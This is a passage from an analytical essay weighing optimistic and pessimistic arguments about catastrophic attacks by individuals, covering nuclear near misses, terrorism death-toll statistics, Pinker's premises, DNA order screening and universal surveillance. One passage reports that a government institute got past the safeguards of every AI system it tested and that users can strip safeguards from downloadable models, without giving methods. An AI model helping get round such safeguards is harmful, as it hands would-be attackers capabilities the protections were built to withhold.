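Historians disagree about how close the other near misses came to nuclear use. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) concludes from declassified documents and interviews that the world has been lucky, and that individuals sometimes prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. According to Ambinder's *Saved By Accident*, the historian Martin Sherwin attributed the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis to dumb luck. In *"On the brink"—really?*, Tertrais (2017) examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and found that none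 had come close to nuclear use, and that the people in charge had been careful, with rare exceptions.

A larger number of near misses does not by itself mean a higher hazard. If all 49 of Tertrais's cases were real chances for nuclear use, the rule of three would bound the average chance of disaster in each at 3/49, or about 6 per cent. The cases span roughly 72 years, or 0.68 a year, so the annual bound would be 4.2 per cent, the same as the 3/72 we would get from the years alone. A longer list lowers the bound for each case in exact proportion. We learn more only by finding out how close particular cases came, such as whether one person's refusal was the last safeguard against a launch or several others remained.

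This information is hard to get. Bennett notes that governments have strong incentives to hide nuclear close calls and how their warning and launch procedures work, so there are probably cases nobody outside government knows about. Shah has the opposite worry, that the stories people do hear are likely to be sensationalised.

### From a few leaders to millions of people

Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Counting from when each first got them, they have gone roughly 500 state-years since Nagasaki without using one. If one leader in each state could have ordered an attack, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.6 per cent on the yearly chance that a given leader would do so. Applied to 3,000 biologists, that limit would allow up to 18 catastrophes a year, so 81 years of nuclear restraint put no useful limit on the danger from individuals.

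Leaders also have reasons for restraint that an individual attacker may lack. Their enemies would know where to retaliate, and retaliation would destroy their country, while a lone attacker might stay anonymous or want to die. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a taboo against nuclear use that some scholars believe has held among leaders since 1945. Breaking it would shock a leader's allies, but a person with private grievances has no allies to consider. On the other hand, leaders in a crisis may fear that the enemy will strike first, which gives them an incentive to attack that no biologist has.

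Someone can be optimistic about nuclear weapons without being optimistic about malice. Shah says he applies his view mainly to accidents, because almost everybody wants to prevent those, while some people may want a conflict. He infers from the lack of accidents that something has been preventing them. That could largely be people trying hard to avoid accidents, whereas an attacker would be trying to cause harm.

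### From small attacks to large ones

Attacks that kill a few people are common enough that we can try to estimate the chance of a much larger one from the distribution of their death tolls. Clauset and Woodard (2013) did this in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, using 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007. Among attacks that killed at least ten people, the death tolls roughly followed a power law, in which the chance of at least x deaths falls as x^(−1.4). An attack ten times as deadly is therefore about 25 times as rare. Very large attacks are rare under a power law, but much more likely than they would be under a bell curve.

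They asked how surprising the New York attack of 11 September 2001 was, given that it killed 2,749 people and the next largest attack in the data killed about 500. They removed the New York attack, drew 10,000 random resamples of the rest, and fitted a power law to each. Under the power law, about one deadly attack in 37,000 would be that large, which gives a 30 per cent chance of at least one in the forty years. They also tried two curves that make very large attacks less likely.

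| Curve | Chance of at least one attack that large, 1968–2007 | Forecast for 2012–2021, with 2,000 deadly attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 46% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 31% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 19% |

When Clauset and Woodard also estimated from the data where the power law begins, the first estimate rose to 35 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 18 to 67. They conclude that an attack of that size was not a statistical fluke. The forecasts depend heavily on the number of attacks. With 400 a year, the chance for the decade falls to between 4 and 12 per cent.

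No single terrorist attack from 2012 to 2021 killed as many people as the one in New York, although Islamic State fighters murdered more than a thousand captured recruits near Tikrit in June 2014. The power-law forecast in the table gave a 54 per cent chance of a decade without such an attack, and the log-normal forecast gave an 81 per cent chance. The decade's outcome therefore favours the log-normal forecast by only 1.5 to 1.

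Pinker objects to using such curves for extreme events. He argues that the few data points at the far end stray too much from any smooth line to give a usable probability, so we know only that very bad things can happen. Torres replied that this is reason enough to spend modest sums on studying them. Torres also pointed out that Pinker had earlier written that a power law makes extreme terrorist attacks unlikely but not astronomically unlikely. Torres then cited an informal survey in which experts gave a median chance of 19 per cent that humanity would die out by 2100, but that survey recorded opinions, which Pinker objects to using as evidence.

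For an attack the size of 11 September, Pinker's objection is too strong. Clauset and Woodard allowed for the scattered data and uncertainty about the right curve, and their main estimates still differ by only about a factor of three. His objection is much more convincing for catastrophes. Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity is about 1.2 billion deaths, more than 400,000 times the New York toll. Extending the power law that far, assuming 2,000 attacks a year, gives one such attack in about 1.5 billion years. But Clauset and Woodard found a flatter curve for international attacks alone, and extending it gives one such attack in about 11 million years.

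Neither figure should reassure anyone. The attacks behind these curves were mostly shootings and bombings, and no ordinary bomb could kill a billion people. A contagious disease spreads by a different process, so a curve fitted to these attacks can't show how its death tolls would vary. Clauset and Woodard caution that their forecasts assume a stable process, which changes in technology could disrupt. Their data also reflect past policing, which might not stop a new kind of attack.

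The record of biological attacks is too short to show that catastrophic ones are very rare. The 33 attacks counted from 1970 to 2019 killed nine people. By the rule of three, as many as 9 per cent of such attacks could be capable of killing far more people, and there would still have been a 5 per cent chance that none of the 33 did.

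## The argument for optimism, premise by premise

Optimists do not rely on the clean record alone. The chapter *Existential Threats* in Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* also gives reasons why nobody has destroyed civilisation and why nobody is likely to. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Very few people want mass harm.
2. Even fewer have the skill to cause it.
3. Most of those who try will fail, or the police will catch them.
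4. Societies recover from the attacks that succeed.
5. Technology does not give one person enough power to end civilisation.

The first four come from Pinker's shrinking fractions. He takes the fifth from Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine.

Only the first premise is about what people want, and technology can change the others. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million wants mass harm, one in a thousand of those has the skill to attempt it, one in a hundred skilled attackers succeeds, and one successful attack in a hundred ends civilisation. In a world of eight billion people, 8,000 want mass harm, eight of them have the skill, and the expected number of attacks that end civilisation is 0.0008. If technology gave the skill to one in ten of the 8,000, and one successful attack in ten ended civilisation, the expected number would rise to 0.8, even though people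 were no more malicious than before.

Pinker asks whether the facts should lead a reasonable person to conclude that "humanity is screwed", and answers no. He does not claim that there is no danger. Torres, who wrote a long critique of the chapter, objects that hardly any scholar of global risk thinks humanity is doomed. Most treat these dangers as problems to solve, as Pinker recommends, and many are enthusiastic about technology. The objection is fair. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe this century would be consistent with Pinker's answer and still alarming.

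### Few would-be killers, and most of them incompetent

Pinker supports the first premise by pointing to all the easy attacks that people could commit but don't. His estimate that such attacks happen somewhere in the world "every few years" is far too low, since American adults alone commit four or five public mass shootings a year. But his argument still holds at the higher rate, because hundreds of millions of people could do the same, and the Tylenol murders showed that few people will copy even a cheap and famous method.

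To support the second premise, Pinker lists terrorists who bungled their attacks or their training. One man failed to bring down an airliner with explosives in his shoe, and another failed with explosives in his underwear. An Islamic State instructor demonstrated a suicide vest to his class and killed himself and all 21 students. Pinker guesses that brilliant terrorists are even rarer than we would expect from multiplying the share of terrorists by the share of brilliant people, because terrorism doesn't work and clever people can see that. But as the pilots and engineers showed, people with the ability to do harm sometimes also have the motive.

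Gwern, in *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, adds that the most common number of casualties in a terrorist attack is close to zero, even though far deadlier attacks would be easy. He concludes that either terrorists are stupid or killing is not what matters most to them. If he is right that they mostly care about something else, that supports the first premise, because even among terrorists few are trying to kill as many people as they can. But it weakens the second, because we can learn little about how well a determined killer would do from the record of people who weren't trying very hard to kill.

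Torres's main objection to both Pinker and the historical record is that destructive technology keeps getting more powerful and easier to use, so an attacker needs less and less competence. Pinker quotes the biologist Paul Ewald, who doubted that anyone was close to knowing how to combine genes to make a human pathogen that spreads easily and stays highly lethal. He also quotes the biotechnology expert Robert Carlson, who said that producing a working flu virus was still very difficult. Pinker published these claims in 2018, and they need to be rechecked every few years because what biologists can do may change.

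### Getting caught

Pinker's third premise depends on attackers needing help. A leader has to recruit people who are secretive, competent and loyal to a depraved cause, and each recruit adds to the risk of an informer or a blunder. He also argues that really serious sabotage requires a state. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, required the United States and Israel to work together, with detailed knowledge of the machines. The threat of retaliation deters states but may not deter a lone fanatic.

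Aum Shinrikyo does not fit this premise well, since its leaders involved many people in mass murder for years before the police stopped them. Otherwise the premise is strong as long as large plots need large teams. It does not cover an attack that one person could manage alone, which is what worries Bostrom.

Pinker also wrote that no cyberattack had ever injured anyone, which is no longer true. In June 2024 criminals disabled the computer systems of a company that processed blood tests for London hospitals, and King's College Hospital later found that a delayed result had contributed to a patient's death. One death hardly refutes Pinker's point that such attacks have mostly been a nuisance. But the attackers wanted a ransom, so the attack doesn't show what someone trying to kill people could do.

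### Recovering afterwards

Pinker complains that writers on existential risk move from nuisance to disaster to annihilation without arguing for each step. He thinks civilisation would not collapse if a biological attack killed a million people, and his best evidence is Hiroshima. The disaster sociologist Enrico Quarantelli found that survivors were searching for others within minutes of the explosion. Within a day, employees of twelve banks had gathered in one branch and begun making payments. In the Second World War, both sides bombed cities hoping to make enemy societies collapse, but none did.

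Hiroshima had an undamaged country around it, though, and an epidemic could strike everywhere at once. A better test is the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century. States, churches and markets survived it. That toll is well beyond Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold for "devastation", so devastation in his sense need not end civilisation. But survivors had decades to rebuild before the next serious disaster. If thousands of people could each cause one, attacks could come faster than societies could recover.

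The political scientist John Mueller makes the same argument about terrorism. In *Simplicity and Spook* (2005), he argues that Americans have exaggerated foreign threats since at least 1945. He thinks terrorists could not topple the United States even with extreme attacks, and that overreaction can do the damage they cannot. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later estimated that about 1,600 more Americans than usual died on the roads in the year after September 2001, because people were afraid to fly. Pinker gives larger examples of overreaction, including the invasion of Iraq, which the American government justified by the possibility that Saddam Hussein was building nuclear weapons.

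Mueller's advice to stay calm works best against an attacker who needs a frightened audience, because it denies him most of what he wants. It doesn't thwart an attacker who just wants to kill people.

False alarms are also hard to identify, even afterwards. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent about $100 billion fixing computers that stored years as two digits, and almost nothing went wrong. Pinker calls this a panic because countries and small businesses that had done nothing were fine as well. Torres cites a New York Times account that found much exaggeration but some real dangers, and credited the repairs with helping financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of September 2001. Torres also notes that alarm about the ozone layer in the 1980s led to a treaty that is repairing it. Nothing happens after either a false warning or one that people heed, so telling them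 apart requires evidence of what would have happened if nobody had acted. Pinker could look at computers that nobody had fixed, but no such comparison exists for most warnings about malice.

Much of the rest of Torres's critique concerns Pinker's scholarship. Torres contacted Eric Zencey, whom Pinker quotes on the "seduction" of apocalyptic thinking, and Zencey replied that people keep taking the line completely out of context. Misusing a quotation is bad, but the five premises don't depend on this one. Torres repeated the criticisms in Salon, and Pinker answered them in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), published on Why Evolution Is True.

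### Whether one person can do more damage than before

The last premise matters most, because if it is true, the argument barely depends on the others. Kelly argues that the more powerful a technology is, the more people it takes to turn it into a weapon, and the more of those people will try to prevent harm. In 2012 he claimed that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could have 200 or even 2,000 years earlier.

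The economist Robin Hanson discusses Bostrom's paper in "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He writes that people keep telling him that guns, bombs, germs, planes and hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but he has yet to see anyone show a data series that supports this. He also cites Anders Sandberg, who looked at a standard index of how many people a weapon could theoretically kill. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. However, nuclear weapons are about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47, and the heavier weapons need large teams to support them. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

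The death tolls of recent decades are mostly consistent with Kelly's claim. In 2003 a man started a fire on an underground train in Daegu, South Korea, and 192 people died. Lubitz killed 149 people besides himself. An arsonist in a packed Roman theatre might have killed as many.

Damage to property is a different matter. In May 2000 a student in Manila, Onel de Guzman, released a computer worm called ILOVEYOU that spread to millions of machines within days. He later said that he only wanted other people's passwords to get online for free. Nobody in 1800 could have disrupted offices on several continents in a week, let alone by accident. The worm did because it copied itself at no cost to him. Sandberg's comparison of lethality per dollar suits bombs and rifles, where killing more people means buying more weapons, but it suits epidemics less well because pathogens also copy themselves.

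Schneier (2017), in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, makes this objection to Pinker directly. Pinker cites Schneier, a security expert, as an ally because Schneier once asked where all the terrorist attacks were. But Schneier also thinks that as weapons and malware become more powerful, a single attacker can cause more destruction than ever before. He and Pinker could both be right. If technology makes each attacker ten times as dangerous while attackers become twenty times rarer, total harm halves even though the worst case gets worse.

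Hanson's request for data is reasonable, but he should ask for a measure of capability instead of a series of past deaths. If a technology made it possible for one person to kill a million people, the death series would stay flat until somebody did it, while a measure of capability would give earlier warning. Reading a human genome cost roughly $100 million in 2001 and costs less than $1,000 today. This shows a clear trend in what people can do with biology, but not in how dangerous it is, because cheap sequencing also helps the people who track outbreaks and design vaccines. Nobody has a good measure of the difference between capability and danger.

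In 2017 Pinker bet the astronomer Martin Rees $400 that "bioterror or bioerror" would not cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Ridley (2024) expected Rees to pay, but thought this would be the wrong result. Covid-19 killed more than a million people in the first half of 2021, so the outcome depends on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. If it did, the escape was presumably an accident, so Rees could have won without any malicious act.

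### From malice to incentives

If malice is as rare as Pinker thinks, companies chasing profit and governments chasing advantage may be a bigger danger than murderous individuals. A commenter on *Which World Gets Saved*, a 2018 forum post by the economist Philip Trammell, drew this conclusion from Pinker's chapter. The commenter did not fully agree with Pinker, and wanted to know first how many people would copy the first successful attacker.

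The conclusion is plausible but doesn't follow from the rarity of malice alone. It also depends on how dangerous the incentives are, and on how much the same effort would reduce the danger from incentives or from malice. If incentives caused 90 per cent of the risk and malice 10 per cent, an easy measure that halved the danger from malice would still reduce the total risk more than a difficult one that cut the danger from incentives by a twentieth.

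Trammell's argument gives another reason the source of a danger matters. People usually value preventing a catastrophe by how good they expect the future to be. Trammell says they should instead consider how good it would be given that the catastrophe would otherwise have happened, because a world that nearly destroyed itself may not be typical.

Suppose that humanity is equally likely to be peaceful or violent by nature. In a peaceful world, the chance of a civilisation-ending war this century is 1 per cent, and in a violent one it is 20 per cent. If a disarmament programme prevents such a war, the chance that it has saved a violent world is:

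0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95%

An asteroid is equally likely to hit a peaceful world or a violent one, so deflecting it saves a violent world only half the time. If a peaceful future is worth 100 and a violent one 10, the asteroid programme saves a future worth 55 on average, and the disarmament programme saves one worth about 14. If the violent future is cruel enough to be worth −20, these averages fall to 40 and −14, so preventing the war would make things worse on average. Trammell suggests that war would then act as a "fuse" that cuts the power before the house burns down.

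Several commenters resisted this. One pointed out that behaviour depends heavily on circumstances, so one leader's decision to start a war is poor evidence about people in general or about what they will be like in a thousand years. Another said Pinker thinks that institutions and norms hold violent instincts in check, not that people are peaceful by nature, so the question is how far progress in restraining those instincts will continue. A third noted that many catastrophes would be accidents.

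The argument is weakest when the danger comes from lone attackers. Suppose one possible world contains ten people who would kill everyone and another contains a thousand. A world that somebody has just saved from such a person is probably the second one, but even there only one person in eight million would kill everyone. Everyone else could be as kind as people in the first world. The table applies the same reasoning to the types of danger that commenters listed.

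| Source of the danger | Example in the discussion | What it suggests about the world that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Lone attackers | A terrorist with a biology laboratory | Very little, as one person in billions is enough |
| Small groups | Extremist militias | Slightly more, as the members had to find and trust each other |
| Companies | AI firms that neglect safety | Businesses can profit by endangering other people |
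| Governments | The North Korean military | Leaders will risk mass death, and enough people obey them |
| Shared incentives | Carbon emissions | People can fail to prevent a harm that almost nobody wants |

Someone who accepts Trammell's reasoning has an extra reason to prevent attacks by individuals, because a world saved from such an attack is close to an average one. They have less reason to stop at a narrow fix for a company or a government, since the same incentives will remain.

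One commenter argued that if a defence against bioterrorism turns out to have prevented extinction, then the world contains more people who are both capable and murderous than we thought, and the next one may use a different technology. The commenter saw this as a reason to favour measures that work against anyone who wants to cause massive harm, whatever their method.

*Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely (I)* describes a later version of the idea, from the philosopher William MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). If the risk of an existential catastrophe is 20 per cent, eliminating it raises the future's expected value by at most a quarter, whereas making the surviving world better might multiply its value several times. This comparison doesn't establish how much anyone can affect the far future. A reviewer of Trammell's post often used this style of reasoning but was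 not sure it had ever led to a useful conclusion.

### Optimism that depends on doing the work

Nielsen takes a position between Pinker's and Bostrom's. He starts by asking why violence has fallen and most people are much safer, even though science has given individuals more and more power over the past four centuries, which ought to have made life more dangerous. He answers that societies have become very good at providing safety through laws, norms, inspections and cooperation.

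He therefore accepts Pinker's history but not that the trend will continue by itself. In his view, some optimists about technology treat safety as someone else's job, while many pessimists see stopping as the only hope. He wants to speed up work on safety together with work on new capabilities, which he calls "coceleration". He compares denying the danger to responding to a cancer diagnosis by choosing optimism and carrying on as normal.

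The danger Nielsen has in mind is a "recipe for ruin", a simple and cheap set of instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. None is known today. He expects that someone will eventually discover one if science continues under present institutions, though he says this is an intuition he can't prove. He suspects that physicists and chemists share it more often than economists do because they have a better feel for what may remain undiscovered in nature. Whether something counts as a recipe for ruin also depends on what else exists. A pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to one that is already immune. Some recipes might be so hard to defend against that the only protection would be never to discover them.

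Markets supply some kinds of safety well. After several crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, customers stopped buying it and its competitors built safer planes. But markets do badly when the harm is slow, hard to see or falls on strangers. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. These were much safer for the owner but turned out to be destroying the ozone layer. Governments had to agree on a treaty to phase them out, and it helped that DuPont, the largest producer, had already been looking for substitutes.

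Protection against malice is mostly of the second kind. A laboratory that orders DNA gains nothing when the supplier checks whether other customers are terrorists, and it may have to pay more and wait longer. If Nielsen is right, we should expect too little of this protection unless somebody deliberately provides it.

### Fewer people with the means

Measures against malice can target any part of the calculation by reducing the number of capable people, making them less willing to attack, increasing the number of people an attack needs, or making an attack less likely to succeed.

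The simplest way to reduce the number of capable people (N) is to control access. American laboratories must register to work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the FBI screens the people who handle them. These rules keep out most of the population, but if investigators were right that Ivins sent the anthrax letters, the attacker had access through his job.

Many companies that make DNA to order voluntarily check each order and who placed it. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers nevertheless filled an order containing genetic sequence from the 1918 influenza virus. Even if each supplier refused 95 per cent of dangerous orders, an attacker who tried all 38 would still find a seller 86 per cent of the time, assuming the suppliers' mistakes were independent. Screening therefore moves the need for universal restraint from billions of people to a few dozen companies.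 This is a great improvement, because a government can inspect that many companies, and they can warn each other about orders they have refused.

The rules are unfinished. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revised version within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. The European Commission proposed compulsory checks that December.

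AI companies try to limit N by training their models to refuse dangerous requests and running separate filters that block dangerous answers. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. But its experts needed about 40 times as long to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse as they did for another model released six months earlier. Someone with little skill would presumably need even longer.

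Amodei says these filters account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. A competitor can save that money by leaving them out, so he thinks voluntary action will not be enough. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, users can remove its safeguards and the company can't take it back. The level of protection depends on the least careful supplier, as it does with DNA.

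### Less willing people, or more of them needed

Lowering the per-person rate (p) is harder to do and much harder to measure. The best evidence concerns imitation. In 1987 newspapers in Vienna agreed to stop printing sensational reports of suicides on the underground, and within months suicides and attempts there fell by more than three quarters. Reporters could similarly give mass killers less fame, though nobody has shown that this would have a comparable effect.

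Another approach is to ensure that people like Lubitz have less to lose by asking for help. Since 2021, European airlines have had to offer their pilots a support programme run largely by other pilots. Deliberate crashes happen perhaps once in every million or two million pilot-years, so it would take decades to learn whether the programme prevents any.

Raising the number of people an act requires (k) can lower the risk far more than a modest reduction in p, as the two-person rule for nuclear weapons showed, but it can also cause problems. Days after the Germanwings crash, the European aviation safety agency recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times. A year later it let airlines decide, and in 2017 Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the rule. German airlines argued that it did not improve safety and created new risks, since a flight attendant had to enter the cockpit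 whenever a pilot left.

In biology, a DNA supplier could similarly refuse to ship a dangerous order until a safety officer at the customer's institution had confirmed it. The officer would be assigned, like a missile officer's partner, so the customer couldn't choose a friend. Amodei worries that autonomous drones are pushing k in the opposite direction.

### Earlier detection and stronger defence

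People who plan attacks often tell someone. The US Secret Service examined 67 averted plots against American schools and found that classmates were most likely to have noticed and reported something. Pinker, too, expects that countries will have to keep up surveillance and interception. These methods work less well against someone who has no friends and needs no supplies.

Detecting an outbreak early still helps when nobody has detected the plot behind it. SecureBio sequences genetic material from wastewater to look for unfamiliar pathogens as well as known ones. If an outbreak doubles twice a week, it is a sixteenth of the size when found two weeks sooner.

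Pinker is hopeful about defence because the same advances that help attackers also help doctors, "and there are many more of them". Covid-19 vaccines are the best example. Scientists designed, tested and produced them in less than a year, when earlier vaccines had usually taken many years. But the official death toll had already reached about 1.5 million by the time Britain gave the first doses in December 2020.

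Amodei has doubts because of that delay. A contagious agent spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, develop a treatment and deliver it to huge numbers of people. Unless they are extremely fast, most of the harm happens before the treatment arrives. He supports better defences but expects prevention to matter more for now. Sotos has similar doubts. Even a thousand vaccine researchers may need months, so the number of defenders, which reassures Pinker, does not resolve these doubts.

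Ventilation, air filters and good masks avoid part of the problem. They work against pathogens nobody has identified yet, and people can install filters years before they need them. These defences also reduce ordinary flu, so the money isn't wasted if no attack ever comes.

Governments pay for most defences against attacks that may never happen, and their interest comes and goes, which leads to the undersupply that Nielsen describes. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA vaccines had been the first to arrive during the pandemic. The White House's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut the agency that funds emergency vaccines and drugs by about 36 per cent.

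### Watching everyone

If these measures were not enough, Bostrom thinks the remaining option would be to stop people before they act. He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that nobody is allowed to take off. Computers analyse the recordings and alert a human officer when somebody seems to be preparing something terrible. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of global output.

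Such a system is less accurate than it sounds because malice is rare. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's eight billion people would commit mass murder, and that the system detects 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags one harmless person in 10,000. It would flag 7,200 dangerous people and about 800,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged would be dangerous, and the officers would have to decide what to do with the rest.

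Bostrom accepts that the proposal could make tyranny easier to impose and harder to overthrow. He presents it as something a vulnerable world might need, and ours may not be one. But he says almost nothing in the paper about the drawbacks of stronger policing and global government, on the grounds that they are already well known.

Hanson objects to this omission, arguing that if we search for new reasons to want strong government in the future, we should search equally hard for new reasons to fear it. Just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, he suspects that extreme scenarios make bad policy, because it is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more government against one that government would cause. He adds that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly. He would rather improve governments in general, so that people get the benefits of governance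 with fewer of the harms.

The survival formula makes his point more precise. Suppose universal surveillance cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.3 per cent, the figure for Sotos's 3,000 biologists, to 0.03 per cent. If we counted permanent tyranny as equally bad, the world would be worse off if surveillance also created a yearly risk of tyranny greater than 0.27 per cent. Such a system puts immense power in a few hands. There is no reason to think the people who seek that power are as harmless as the average person, and Althaus worries about them more than about the omnicidal.

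In a world of easy nukes, the yearly risk would be close to 100 per cent, and almost any government would be better than none. The dispute is therefore largely about timing. Bostrom wants the world to build the capacity for surveillance in advance, because there may be no time to build it after a dangerous discovery. Hanson's argument implies that this capacity is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if no one ever makes such a discovery.

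Governments can monitor the materials that dangerous technologies require without monitoring everyone. Checking orders for DNA affects only the small number of people who buy it, and controls on uranium are similar. These controls work because the dangerous technologies we know of need something scarce that few people sell. They wouldn't work against easy nukes, which would need only glass, metal and a battery.
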